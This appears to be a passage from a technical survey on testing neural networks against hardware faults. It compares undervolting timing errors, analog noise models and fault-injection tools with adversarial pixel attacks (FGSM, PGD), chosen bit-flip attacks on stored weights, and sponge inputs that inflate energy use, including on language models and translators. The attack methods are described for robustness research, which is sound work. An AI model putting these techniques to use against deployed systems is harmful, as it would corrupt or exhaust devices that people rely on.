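Timing errors occur while the chip computes, so a simulation needs an error rate per operation. If a layer performs 100 million multiplications per image and one in a million is wrong, each image will have about 100 errors, and their locations will differ from one image to the next. Whether an operation fails also depends on its operands. The slow adder that stored 112 instead of 128 when adding 1 to 127 would add 1 to 64 correctly, because no carry has to pass from one bit to the next.

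In *SecureVolt*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh measured the errors caused by lowering an Intel processor's voltage. They held the clock at 2.2 GHz and reduced the voltage in 1 mV steps while repeating the same instruction. Between 103 and 145 mV below the base voltage, some multiplications gave wrong products, though the same multiplication did not always fail when repeated. Additions, subtractions, shifts and bitwise operations never failed. In the run where they counted errors by bit, the sign bit and the lowest eight bits of the product never flipped, probably because the circuit settles those bits quickly.

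One of the wrong products they list has six wrong bits among seven neighbouring positions, which independent flips at a low rate would almost never produce. Where the errors occur also depends on the processor. In the 2-nanometre design that Maras and colleagues simulated, the slowest circuits were adders, so a model built from the Intel measurements would put errors in the wrong part of that chip.

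The rate rose very steeply. The first fault took about a billion multiplications at 107 mV below the base voltage, and about 100,000 at 115 mV below, a 10,000-fold increase over 8 mV. Omidi and colleagues describe this kind of rise with the formula

P ≈ e^(−β(V − Vmin))

where P is the probability of a fault, Vmin is the lowest stable voltage and β is a constant for the hardware. The Intel figures would give β ≈ 1.15 per millivolt, which means that each millivolt roughly triples the rate. Taken literally, the formula makes a fault certain at the lowest *stable* voltage, so it can describe only how steep the curve is. Its starting point has to come from a measurement.

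A software test rarely includes enough of the circuit to work out which operations would be late. Vialatte and Leduc-Primeau (2017), in *A Study of Deep Learning Robustness Against Computation Failures*, say that this would require knowing the specific circuit, so they use two simpler error models. In both, each output of a layer fails independently with probability p, before the activation function. The pessimistic model replaces the output with a random value from the allowed range. The optimistic model replaces it with 0, assuming the hardware has detected the error. The two models bracket the size of the error fairly well, but the probability of an error doesn't depend on the data in either model.

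Other studies simulate the circuit itself. *FATE* (2018) does this for a grid of about 65,000 multiply-and-add units, modelled on Google's chip. To save time, one version fully simulates signal delays in only 32 of the 256 columns and injects random errors in the rest. It ran eight times as fast as the full simulation, and its error rate estimates were off by 4.3%. *FATE* and *ThUnderVolt* (2018), which proposes setting the voltage separately for each layer, both report that error rates vary widely between layers. A single error rate for the whole network is therefore a rougher approximation for timing errors than for memory errors.

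Simulating a voltage droop also requires modeling how long it lasts. Suppose the supply voltage dips for 4 nanoseconds on a compute grid that runs at 1 GHz and performs about 65,000 operations per clock cycle. The dip covers four cycles, or about 260,000 operations, and if 1% of them fail, about 2,600 errors hit one small part of one layer. An error rate per operation doesn't distinguish this burst from the same number of errors spread evenly over the whole inference. These are different tests, and it isn't obvious which is harder for the network.

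### Gaussian noise in analog chips

Analog chips that add up products as currents often store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Every value in such a chip is slightly inexact, so testers change all of them a little instead of a few of them a lot. Qin and Vucinic (2018), in *Noisy Computations during Inference*, give the two standard forms:

- additive: y′ = y + z, where z has mean 0 and standard deviation σ
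- multiplicative: y′ = y × z, where z has mean 1 and standard deviation σ

Here y is the sum that enters the activation function. Additive noise represents disturbances that don't depend on the signal, such as those from sensing a current or reading a memory cell. Multiplicative noise represents errors that grow with the signal, which Qin and Vucinic associate with programming the cells and the computation. With σ = 0.1, a sum of 5 typically moves by 0.1 under additive noise and by 0.5 under multiplicative noise. For a sum of 0.1, the typical errors are 0.1 and 0.01, respectively.

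The effect of additive noise with a given σ depends on how large the signals are. If two networks compute the same function but one has activations ten times as large, the same σ disturbs it only a tenth as much. Qin and Vucinic therefore normalised the signals in their digit classifier before adding noise. At σ = 0.4, its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 95.8% with additive noise and to 93.5% with multiplicative noise. Noise strengths are also easy to misread when papers use different notation. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) reports an intensity D, where the variance is 2D, so D = 0.02 corresponds to σ = 0.2.

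That paper also compares noise added before and after the activation function, which it treats as noise in a neuron's input and output channels. With ReLU, if a sum is −3, noise of ±0.2 before the function has no effect because the output is 0 either way. The same noise after the function gives the next layer a value such as 0.2 or −0.2, and ReLU itself could never produce the negative one.

Testers can also apply noise to the weights. Wang, Borras and colleagues, in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, describe two formulas from earlier work. One adds noise with mean 0 to every weight, with a standard deviation σ set for each layer. The other represents drift in memory cells by multiplying each weight by e^λ, where λ has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.1, a typical drift turns 0.5 into about 0.55 or 0.45. This drift can't change a weight's sign, and a weight of 0 stays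 at 0. Additive noise with the same σ typically moves even a weight of 0.01 by about 0.1, so it often changes the sign.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish errors made in writing a weight from noise added each time the chip reads it. The same formula may describe both, but a write error persists, so the tester should draw its noise once and keep it for every input, and draw read noise again for every inference. This choice affects which remedies seem to work. Qin and Vucinic partly overcame strong noise by voting, which can help only if the noise differs from one vote to the next. It wouldn't correct badly written weights, because the network would repeat the same mistake in every vote.

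Gaussian noise is a poor substitute for bit flips, even when both produce the same root-mean-square error. If each bit of an 8-bit weight flips with probability 1%, that error is about 15 steps. Gaussian noise with a σ of 15 steps changes nearly every weight, but almost none by more than 60 steps. The bit flips leave 92% of the weights unchanged and move about 1% of them by roughly 128 steps, or more than 8σ, so a network could easily tolerate one kind of error and fail under the other.

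### When noise gets called a power fluctuation

Adding Gaussian noise to a network's activations tests the effect of power fluctuations only if a measured or simulated link connects the supply voltage to the distribution of the errors. Barut (2024), in *Development of Process, Voltage and Temperature Variation Aware Highly Energy-Efficient Deep Neural Networks*, builds such a link for a 65-nanometre accelerator. The method converts a probability distribution for the supply voltage into one for the delay of each path, then calculates the probability that a signal arrives after the clock tick. Barut compared the result for one multiply-and-add unit with a simulation of 1,500 random samples, and reports decent accuracy at about 808 times the simulation's speed.

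The example path from the section on voltage uses 90% of the clock period at 0.90 V, and by the same delay formula it misses the tick once the supply falls below about 0.824 V. If the supply varies around 0.90 V on a bell curve, this happens about 0.55% of the time with a standard deviation of 30 mV and about 0.007% of the time with 20 mV. Reducing the fluctuation by a third makes errors about 80 times rarer. A tester who picks a σ for the activations without such a calculation cannot know which of these supplies, if either, the test represents.

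Jiao, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *An assessment of vulnerability of hardware neural networks*, extracted errors under twenty operating conditions and injected them in software. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the network's features, taking its mean and spread from hardware simulated at 0.6 V and 0.8 V. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) similarly models analog memory arrays by matching the noise in each layer to the difference between the analog and digital outputs. This noise represents the arrays' imperfections, but not their power supply.

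In other papers the link is weaker. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) uses Gaussian noise because it is common in nature and had worked in earlier studies, and describes it only as analog noise. Debnath and colleagues name voltage fluctuations among the causes of the faults they simulate, but set the fault rate freely. *Memristor Based Binary Convolutional Neural Network Architecture With Configurable Neurons* comes closest to mislabelling. It describes a chip whose neurons output 0 V or 3.3 V, attributes fluctuations in these voltages to circuit noise, and assumes that they follow a bell curve. If 3.3 V stands for 1, an output of 3.63 V stands for 1.1. The model is expressed in volts, but the spread is assumed rather than measured. None of these papers adds plain Gaussian noise and calls it a power fluctuation, so the mistake may be tempting but not common.

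Even with the right σ, independent noise differs from a supply problem, because a supply disturbance affects all the circuits on that supply together. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1. If every input is too high by 0.01, the sum is too high by 1.0. If each input has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the errors mostly cancel and the sum is typically off by only 0.03. Independent noise can also be the harsher test. In a ReLU network without constant offsets, independent errors of 5% in a layer's outputs can change the top label, but a sagging supply that scales all those outputs by the same 5% can't, because it scales the final scores by 5% too.

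Adding noise to the input is the least faithful way to simulate a power fluctuation. The noise enters only once, before the first layer, and the rest of the computation runs without errors, whereas an unstable supply can disturb any layer. Gaussian noise on the pixels tests the effect of a poor sensor, unless the camera itself is on the unstable supply. Low voltage can corrupt an image stored in the chip's memory, but the resulting errors are bit flips. If the top bit of an unsigned 8-bit pixel flips, a brightness of 100 becomes 228, while most of the pixels around it are unchanged.

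## How these tests differ from attacks that alter pixels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers call models "robust" if they resist such inputs or if they tolerate hardware errors, but a model can easily do one without the other.

### How a pixel attack finds its change

A pixel-norm attack may change the image by any δ whose size stays within a limit ε. Two ways of measuring that size, called norms, are common:

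- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

In a grey-scale image of 100 × 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of 1. Turning a single black pixel white gives a distance of 1 by both measures. An L∞ limit therefore restricts how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels can change.

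Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give a reason for using L∞. Many images store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier has no good reason to change its answer when no pixel has moved by more than that. They also proposed a quick way to find a harmful change, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

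δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL)

The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether a little more brightness would raise or lower the loss. FGSM brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, whichever raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, it made one digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of the images. People can still read the digits easily despite this large change because the originals are almost purely black and white.

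The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes an L2 version of FGSM, which divides the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking signs. The survey also reports that FGSM's error rates on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε rose from 2 to 32, presumably out of 255. Raising the limit 16-fold can't make the true worst case milder, so the flat error rates suggest that one big step misses much of the possible damage.

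Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each one. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, write a step under the L∞ norm as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

where y is the correct label, α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. If a pixel starts at 0.60 and ε is 0.1, three downward steps of 0.04 would take it to 0.48, and Π sets it to 0.50. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that PGD runs from different random starting points often end in similarly harmful changes. This makes it less likely that a much worse change exists nearby, but it doesn't prove it.

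### Three problems in symbols

Let f(x; w) be the network's output for input x with stored weights w. The three problems are then:

1. **Pixel attack:** the maximum of L(f(x + δ; w), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
2. **Random hardware errors:** the average of L(f(x; Bₚ(w)), y), where Bₚ flips each stored bit at random with probability p.
3. **Chosen bit flips:** the maximum of L(f(x; w′), y) over all w′ that differ from w in at most k bits.

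The second formula covers errors in stored weights. For errors in activations or in arithmetic, the random change applies to those values instead.

An attacker who chooses bit flips corrupts the stored weights, as random memory errors do, but searches for the most harmful changes, as a pixel attacker does. The attacker can flip at most k bits, and this limit on the Hamming distance (the number of bits that differ) replaces the limit on the pixel norm. A pixel attacker can usually tailor a change to each image, but the same flipped weights process every image, so in practice the bit-flip attacker maximises the loss over a batch of images.

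Stutz and colleagues search for harmful bit flips with a version of projected gradient descent (PGD). They adjust a floating-point copy of the weights to raise the loss, then project the result back to weights that differ from the original in at most k bits. Up to 320 flips raised the test error above 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Training the network on adversarial bit errors reduced the error to 26.22%. Training on random errors while tightly limiting the size of the weights also protected the network surprisingly well, though less than adversarial training did.

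In a network with a million 8-bit weights, 320 flips would change 0.004% of the bits, while a random test at p = 1% would flip about 80,000. A network could plausibly keep working after the 80,000 random flips and fail after the 320.

At 26.22%, more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong, and a better search might find bit flips that cause more errors. Stutz and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a defence stored weights in binary form to stop a known bit-flip attack. Other researchers soon defeated it with a targeted version of that attack.

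### Two examples by hand

Take a model that multiplies three pixels by three weights, adds up the products and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The weights are (0.5, −0.25, 0.25) and the pixels are (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), so the score is

0.5 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.35

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1. The most harmful change lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second, giving (0.5, 0.3, 0.3) and a score of 0.25. For a linear model, FGSM produces exactly this change. The answer stays "yes", as it would for any limit below 0.35.

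If the pixels stay the same but the sign bit of the first weight flips, the weight becomes −0.5 and the score becomes −0.3 − 0.05 + 0.1 = −0.25. This changes the answer to "no", a failure that the pixel attack did not reveal.

The same model also shows how random errors differ from chosen ones. If the weights are 8-bit integers with a scale of 1/128, they take up 24 bits. Only two of these, the top bits of the first and third weights, can reverse the answer by flipping alone. An attacker with k = 1 picks one of them and always succeeds. With random flips at p = 1%, about 2% of simulated chips give the wrong answer for this input, and those chips get it wrong every time.

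A larger model can behave the other way round. Suppose it has 10,000 weights, each either 0.01 or −0.01, and the score is 0.5. If the attacker moves every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the score falls by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

which is twice the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule: the largest shift is ε times the average size of the weights times their number, so it grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays the same. Random changes of +0.01 or −0.01 mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.01.

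Bit flips are much less effective here. If the 256 steps of the 8-bit format just cover the range from −0.01 to 0.01, flipping a weight's top bit changes the weight by about 0.01. No pixel is brighter than 1, so each flip shifts the score by at most about 0.01, and it takes at least about 50 flips to erase the margin. All 50 have to lower the score, so they must occur in positive weights. At p = 1%, about 100 top bits flip, but roughly half of them raise the score. Even with every pixel at full brightness and the lower bits included, the net shift is typically around 0.12, so a reversal would be very rare.

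This result depends heavily on the scale. If one unusually large weight forces the format to cover −1 to 1, flipping a top bit moves any weight by about 1, so a single flip can reverse the answer. The pixel attack would be about as effective as before.

Deep networks aren't linear, so we can't infer much from these examples about how large either effect would be in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to pixel attacks because they behave almost linearly near an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The examples still show that passing one kind of test doesn't imply passing the other.

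### What each test assumes and what a pass establishes

| | Pixel attack | Random hardware errors | Chosen bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input | Weights, activations or results of operations | Stored weights |
| Limit | Norm of at most ε | Error rate p, with no fixed cap on the damage | At most k bits |
| Who or what chooses the change | An attacker | Chance, under a fault model | An attacker |
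| Next input | Usually a new change | Same flips in weak memory cells, new timing errors | Same flips until the device reloads its weights |
| Access | Control of the input, plus the weights or many queries | No attacker needed | The weights, plus a way to flip particular bits |
| A pass establishes | The attack found no harmful change within ε | Acceptable average accuracy at rate p, if the fault model fits | The search found no harmful set of k flips |

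An attacker who alters pixels needs fairly little access. Paul and Zuzak consider attacks on small networks running on microcontrollers, where the attacker never touches the device. The attacker may know the weights, or may send the device many inputs, train a substitute model on its outputs and attack the substitute instead.

Choosing particular bits on somebody else's device is harder. Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, conclude that deliberately causing faults is practical in many situations, especially when the attacker has the device in hand, and that the equipment often costs less than $1,000. Some methods need no physical access. But Breier and Hou also note that most fault attacks on neural networks assume the attacker can select exactly which bits flip, and cheap methods don't usually offer that precision. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025),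 in *SoK*, note that lowering the supply voltage is easy and inexpensive but affects the whole chip, which makes it difficult to place an error precisely.

An attacker who crudely lowers a sensor's supply voltage may cause something close to random bit flips at a high rate. A test that flips random bits would model this better than a search over k chosen bits, even though the harm is intentional. Stutz and colleagues similarly argue that training on random bit errors also protects against malicious changes in voltage.

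If a network withstands a pixel attack, that shows only that one search found no change that fools it. Ruling out every such change within ε requires a mathematical proof, usually called a certificate, and the proof has to establish the right property. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tested a small network that reads electrical brain signals and decides which of four movements a person is imagining. At ε = 0.25, the PGD attack reduced the network's average accuracy from 59.4% to 33.7%, yet a certificate-style check passed for all nine people.

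The check only guaranteed a bound on how far the network's output scores could move, and that bound was too loose to ensure that the correct label kept the highest score. Bindra also ran a stricter check, which compared the bound with the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest. It certified no examples at any ε above zero, which was the appropriate warning. The failure in the paper's title therefore refers to the first check, which didn't test whether the label could change.

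A certificate of robustness to pixel changes also doesn't cover errors in the weights, because the proof assumes the weights don't change. It may not even cover errors in the memory that holds the image, because flipping a pixel's top bit changes its value by far more than the usual L∞ limits allow.

### Inputs that use more energy

Some disturbances don't fit neatly into the table. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, looked for inputs that make a model use as much energy or time as possible. The attacker changes only the input, as in a pixel attack, but aims to increase energy use or running time instead of causing a wrong label. The input doesn't have to resemble an existing one; it only needs the normal size and range of values.

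Language models were very vulnerable. They split text into pieces called tokens, and unfamiliar strings need more of them. The misspelling "Athazagoraphpbia" takes 7 tokens, while the correct spelling takes 4, and a string of the same length broken up by slashes takes 16. Some inputs also make a translator produce a very long output. For one English–German translator, inputs of size 15 raised a graphics processor's energy use from 8.6 to 239 joules. On Microsoft's online translator, inputs of 50 characters increased the response time from 1 millisecond to up to 6 seconds.

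Sponge attacks can raise energy use much less in image classifiers, because every image goes through the same layers at the same size. The attack works on these models only if the hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. ReLU produces many zeros, and a sponge image reduces their number. On a simulated chip of this kind, Shumailov and colleagues measured only 1–3% more energy use than with natural images.

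Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, also found small differences, and in several of their comparisons sponge images took slightly less energy to process than ordinary ones. Sponge examples are probably a minor threat to a camera that runs a standard image classifier, but they could be a serious problem for a battery-powered device that translates text.

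*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) later extended sponge attacks to spiking networks, using both inputs made for each sample and universal attacks. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, distinguishes attackers who know the model's internals from those who don't. Shumailov and colleagues succeeded both with and without this knowledge. Without it, they sent the model inputs, measured the time or energy each one used, and repeatedly recombined those that used the most.

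A sponge example doesn't itself put a wrong number into the computation, so accuracy tests of either kind would miss it. It belongs with the faults that stop a device from producing a usable answer in time. The proposed defence is to measure how much energy or time normal inputs need and stop any inference that goes well beyond that. The device then reports an error instead of draining its battery. This isn't enough for a car that needs an answer within a fixed time. Such a car has to be designed for the slowest case or have a safe fallback.

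### Inputs that disturb the power supply

An input can also cause hardware errors indirectly, through the current it makes the chip draw. Shumailov and colleagues' inputs sometimes heated a graphics processor past the temperature at which it slows itself down, and occasionally crashed its driver.

In *PWNN*, Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a more direct effect on FPGA chips shared by two users. One user's neural network behaved normally on ordinary inputs, but certain other inputs made so much of its circuitry switch at once that the shared supply voltage dropped, causing timing errors in a neighbouring encryption circuit or adder. The researchers had designed the network for this purpose, and the errors were in a separate circuit, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary classifier has such inputs or that they would corrupt its own answers.

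Pixel attacks assume that the arithmetic is correct for every input, and random-fault tests usually assume that errors are independent of the input. Neither assumption holds if the input affects the supply voltage enough to cause errors. The error rate p then becomes a function of the input, p(x), and a tester has to model the current as well as the network. Yuzawa and Tomizuka's phone measurements, in which merged layers caused bursts of current, suggest that the software's layout would matter too.

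Ordinary adversarial images also change a chip's power consumption, but only slightly. Paul and Zuzak use this change to detect such images. On two microcontrollers, their method missed 40 adversarial inputs in 318,400 tests and raised no false alarms. In a preliminary experiment, though, single power measurements for a normal and an adversarial image looked almost identical, and the difference became visible only after averaging 150 measurements for each. A difference this small seems unlikely to cause a timing error by itself.

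### Noise that nobody chose

Sensor noise reaches the network through its input, but no attacker selects it. The matching problem is the average loss over random input changes, which is missing from the three formulas above. Bindra ran such tests on the same brain-signal network, alongside PGD:

| Change to the signal | Setting | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.10 | 11.0 |
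| PGD | 0.25 | 25.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.50 | 30.9 |
| Lost channels | 0.10 | 15.6 |
| Lost channels | 0.50 | 28.7 |

The PGD and Gaussian noise settings aren't on a common scale, because 0.25 is a cap on the change for PGD and Gaussian noise has no cap. The table therefore can't show how much more damage a chosen change does than a random one of the same size. It does show that severe random noise can do as much damage as a moderate attack.

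A lost channel is also a borderline case. If an electrode comes loose, the cause is a hardware fault, but the network receives an altered input and computes on it correctly. When choosing a test, it is more useful to know where the wrong number first appears than what physically caused it. Bindra altered the signals after the software had cleaned and rescaled them, and describes the tests as stress on the model's input, not as simulations of a device. The signal from a real noisy electrode might look quite different by the time it reached the network.

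### Do random faults understate the risk?

Security researchers can object that random tests are too lenient. A good average over random faults is not evidence that a network is secure against an attacker. In the example with 10,000 weights, random pixel noise moved the score by about 1/100 as much as an attacker could. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. When they trained a digit classifier with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, it still misread 86–90% of FGSM images, about the same as without the noise. Training on FGSM images reduced this to 17.9%. Stutz and colleagues found that a few hundred well-chosen bit flips were enough to make an unprotected network useless.

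But random tests are mostly used to estimate how often a device will fail in ordinary use. Weak memory cells fail regardless of how important their bits are, so the worst case can be almost uninformative about this rate. Nearly every network with 32-bit floating-point weights would fail a worst-case test with k = 1, because of the top exponent bits. An engineer couldn't tell from that result whether the device will fail once a week or once in 400 years, and might add error correction that the device doesn't need and can't easily power.

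This reply holds only if the simulated errors resemble the real ones. A supply disturbance that shifts many values together, though unplanned, is closer to the worst case than independent flips are. An average over chips can also hide a few bad ones. In the three-weight example, 98% of the chips were right, but the rest would give a wrong answer every time that input came up.

Worst-case searches are also useful in reliability testing. Shumailov and colleagues recommend them for routine safety tests because an input that uses far more energy than usual may turn up by chance. Their results on one language task support this, since random strings of 50 characters used 13.5 times as much energy as natural text, compared with 26.6 times for sponge examples. Random testing therefore reached about half of the worst case they found, whereas in the model with 10,000 weights it reached about 1%. An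 engineer who has only the random result can't tell how close it is to the worst case.

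## How to run a fault-injection test and what to measure

A fault-injection test compares a faulty run with a fault-free one, which is easy. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which errors to inject and repeating the test often enough to learn about failures that may be rare.

### Setting up the test

The tester first fixes everything that shouldn't vary: the trained weights, the test images, the number format and the software that runs the network. Ruospo and colleagues warn that even a small change, such as an update to the weights, could alter the result, so the results apply only to the version of the network tested.

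Bit flips for an 8-bit network have to be injected into the stored integers. This is easy to get wrong because many frameworks simulate 8-bit arithmetic with 32-bit floating-point numbers rounded to the permitted values. Flipping bits in those numbers can produce errors that the shipped network would never have, because a flipped exponent bit can change a value by many orders of magnitude.

The next step is to choose a fault model and a fault rate. The fault model also determines where to inject faults. Weak memory cells are simulated by corrupting stored weights and activations, and slow logic by corrupting the results of arithmetic. It helps to test these sites separately at first, since a combined test doesn't show which site caused the damage.

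Next, the tester runs the network without faults to get a reference. Doing this twice is worthwhile because a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time and get slightly different sums. If the two reference runs disagree on some images, the tester knows that those differences can occur without faults.

For random flips in the weight memory, the whole procedure looks like this:

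```
for each image x:
    reference[x] = run(model, x)

for each bit error rate p in (0.01%, 0.1%, 1%):
    for each chip c in 1 to 300:
        faulty = copy of model, bits flipped at rate p using seed c
        for each image x:
            answer = run(faulty, x)
            save p, c, x, answer, reference[x], true label
```

The line that flips the bits is outside the loop over images because errors in weak memory cells persist, but for timing errors it belongs inside. Each seed produces the fixed random numbers for one simulated chip, so the test uses the same seed at every rate. Saving every answer, instead of only the average accuracy, lets the tester calculate other measures without rerunning the test.

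### Software tools

Researchers have written fault-injection tools for PyTorch and TensorFlow, the most widely used frameworks for building neural networks. *PyTorchFI*, by Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, describes a tool that overwrites weights before inference starts, since they are known in advance. Activations exist only during inference, so the tool attaches a function called a hook to each layer. PyTorch calls the hook when the layer has finished, and the hook changes the selected values before the next layer receives them. Across 19 networks, injecting one error changed the run time by less than 10 milliseconds.

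PyTorchFI can flip a bit, set a value to zero or replace it with a random number. Its default is a random number between −1 and 1, which is a much milder error than a flipped exponent bit can cause. Tests that use the default may therefore overstate how well a network tolerates hardware faults.

*Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) presents PyTorchALFI, an extension of this tool for large test campaigns. It generates all the faults beforehand and saves the layer, position and bit of each one to a file. A tester can then apply the same faults to a second model, for instance one with added protection, and run the original, faulty and protected versions side by side on every image. The protected model therefore can't do better just because it received less harmful faults.

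One of the tool's settings controls whether a weight fault lasts for one image, one batch of images or a full pass through the data. Only a fault that lasts the full pass resembles a weak memory cell. Another setting selects layers in proportion to their size. Without it, a layer with 1,000 weights would receive as many faults as one with 100,000, although random faults in a real memory would hit the larger layer 100 times as often.

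TensorFI works on TensorFlow's graph, the network of connected operations that makes up a model. The graph can't be changed once it has been built, so the tool makes a copy in which every operation can corrupt its own output (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, *TensorFI*, 2020). The copy is slow because its operations run in Python. Injection added 21 to 131 times the run time of the same program with injection switched off, though 10,000 injections took only three to four hours on average. The original version leaves the weights intact, so it can't simulate unreliable weight memory. According to Ruospo and colleagues, a later version, TensorFI+, adds faults in weights and permanent faults.

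TensorFI can inject one fault per run or one fault into each type of operation. Chen and colleagues tried both on a recurrent network, which gave wrong answers in less than 1% of runs with one fault and in about 38% of runs with one fault per type of operation. Both tests used single bit flips, so a paper that reports only "single bit flips" leaves out the setting that caused this difference.

### Injecting faults into the circuit

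Hooks and copied operations change values that a layer has already computed. They can't reach a register inside the multiplier grid, a memory address or a control signal. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest translating lower-level faults into flips of one or more bits in one or more activations. But to do that, the tester has to know how a fault in a given register changes the layer's output.

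A circuit-level simulation can answer this because it follows every register from one clock tick to the next. But it needs the chip's design files, which manufacturers often keep confidential, and it is extremely slow. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which software-level models ran 10,000 to 1,000,000 times as fast as low-level ones. If one inference takes 10 milliseconds in software, 9,604 injections take about a minute and a half. At circuit level, they would take 11 days to 3 years on one machine.

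Loading the circuit into an FPGA can recover much of the speed, because the design then runs as real hardware. Engineers can add circuitry that flips chosen registers. This shows how an error spreads, but not at what voltage the final chip would produce it, because the FPGA's wiring and transistors are different. Engineers can also lower the FPGA's supply voltage, as Salami and colleagues did. That causes real voltage errors, but the tester can't choose where they occur, and they may be specific to that board.

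Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues (2022) combine the two levels in *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors*. They inject faults at the architecture level, model the resulting errors and reuse those models in a faster software simulation. Ruospo and colleagues caution that these error patterns depend on the hardware and on how it schedules the work, so they don't transfer to other chips. The approach is probably most useful for a team that expects to run many tests on one device.

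### How many injections are enough

Even a small network has too many possible faults to test them all routinely. ResNet-20, an image classifier with 268,346 weights, has 17,174,144 possible stuck-bit faults when it uses 32-bit numbers. Injecting all of them took Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues about 37 days (*Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*).

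Most testers inject a random sample instead. *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009) criticised earlier papers for doing this without saying how much confidence the result deserved. The usual formula for the sample size is

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × q × (1 − q)))

where

- n is the number of faults to inject;
- N is the number of possible faults;
- e is the margin of error, so 0.01 means one percentage point either way;
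- t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%;
- q is the expected share of faults that cause a failure.

When N is very large, this comes to almost exactly t² × q × (1 − q) / e². Nobody knows q before the test, so testers usually set it to 0.5, where q × (1 − q) is largest and the formula asks for the most injections. A 1% margin at 95% confidence then needs

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 9,604

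injections. The size of the network hardly matters. In the digit classifier that Ruospo and colleagues tested, the layer with over 205 million possible faults needed only 565 more injections than one with 153,600. A narrower margin is expensive, however: for 0.1%, a large network needs 960,400.

The formula assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure, which is false for neural networks, since a flip in the top exponent bit is far more dangerous than one in the lowest mantissa bit. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues argue that the formula still works for estimating the whole network's failure rate, but not for finding its most vulnerable layers or bits. For ResNet-20, a 1% margin at 99% confidence requires 16,625 injections. Only 27 would land in the first layer, which is less than one for each of the 32 bit positions.

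To compare bit positions within each layer, the researchers had to apply the formula separately to every combination of layer and bit position. This required 4,885,760 injections, or 28% of all possible faults. They reduced the number to 207,837 by estimating q for each bit position from how much flipping that bit changes the weights on average.

### When failures are rare

A dangerous failure may be much rarer than 1%, so even a 1% margin of error can be too wide to estimate its rate usefully. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues give the example of an estimated failure rate of 0.16% with a 5% margin, which means the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5.16%. With a 1% margin, the true rate could still be about seven times the estimate.

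If one fault in 10,000 changes the answer, there is a 38% chance that 9,604 random injections will cause no failures. The tester could then truthfully report a failure rate of 0% with a margin of 1%, and an engineer might conclude that the device is safe.

A sample may also include too few flips of the most damaging bits to measure their failure rates precisely. In a 32-bit network, about 300 of the 9,604 flips hit the top exponent bit. If half of these caused a failure, the margin of error for that bit's failure rate would be nearly 6 percentage points. There would be almost no data on the same bit in one small layer.

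One remedy, used by Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, is to inject a first batch of faults, recalculate the margin of error from the observed failure rate, and add more faults until the margin is narrow enough. When failures are rare, q × (1 − q) is much smaller than the cautious 0.25, so testing can stop early. For a margin of 0.01%, this method needed about 66% fewer injections on ResNet-20 and 90% fewer on MobileNetV2, a larger image classifier, than fixing the sample size in advance.

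The margin of error also covers only the choice of faults, not the choice of images. If a test uses 37 images, as one by Ruospo and colleagues did, the result is precise for those images but may be quite wrong for others.

Tests at a bit error rate p need a different sample size, counted in simulated chips, because all the bit flips in one chip together provide only one observation of how chips vary. If one chip in 100 is bad, a test with 50 simulated chips has a 61% chance of including no bad chips. With 300 chips, as in the pseudocode, the chance falls to 5%.

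### TreeFI: grouping values before sampling

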